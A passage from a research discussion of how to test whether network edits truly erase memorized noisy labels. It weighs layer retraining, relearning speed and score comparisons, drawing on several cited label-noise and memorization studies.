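The label-noise experiments by Ketha and Ramaswamy, Kodge and colleagues, and Mozafari and colleagues mainly measure test accuracy, which can't show whether an edit erased the wrong labels from the network or only corrected its answers. Wrong-label accuracy is more informative, but it also measures only the network's current answers. Testing for erasure requires trying to recover the old ones.

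Layer retraining is one such test, and Maini and colleagues have already applied it to single late layers of ResNet-9. The wrong labels came back almost in full, so replacing one of these layers would have hidden the memorized labels without erasing them.

Another test is to train the edited network on the wrong labels again and check whether it learns them faster than labels it has never seen. For a fair comparison, half of the mislabeled images could get their old wrong label back, while the other half get a different wrong label. If the network relearns "dog" for a cat that once had that label sooner than it learns "frog" for a similar cat, some trace of the old label has survived.

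Ketha and Ramaswamy came closest to this test. They replaced the output layer at epoch 40 and continued training on the noisy labels for 60 more epochs. Test accuracy rose after the edit, then often fell again. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy soon became much the same as it was without the edit, while on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it hardly declined at low and moderate noise. These were single runs without a comparison with unfamiliar wrong labels, so the decline could reflect either a surviving memory or the ordinary speed at which these networks memorize.

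Researchers could use probes to look for traces of the wrong labels without training the network further, but comparing scores may be simpler because a probe can itself memorize random labels. If the edited network gives "dog" a higher average score than the other wrong classes on cat images that were mislabeled "dog", and a network trained without those labels does not, the edit has left a trace of the wrong labels.

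Merullo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on memorized text. When they shifted the position of the prompts given to their edited language model, the average stretch of text it reproduced exactly grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed memories fully, and they expect that further training could bring memorized data back. They did not report a comparable test on the vision transformer, so it is unknown whether the wrong labels it stopped giving would return more easily than it would learn new ones.
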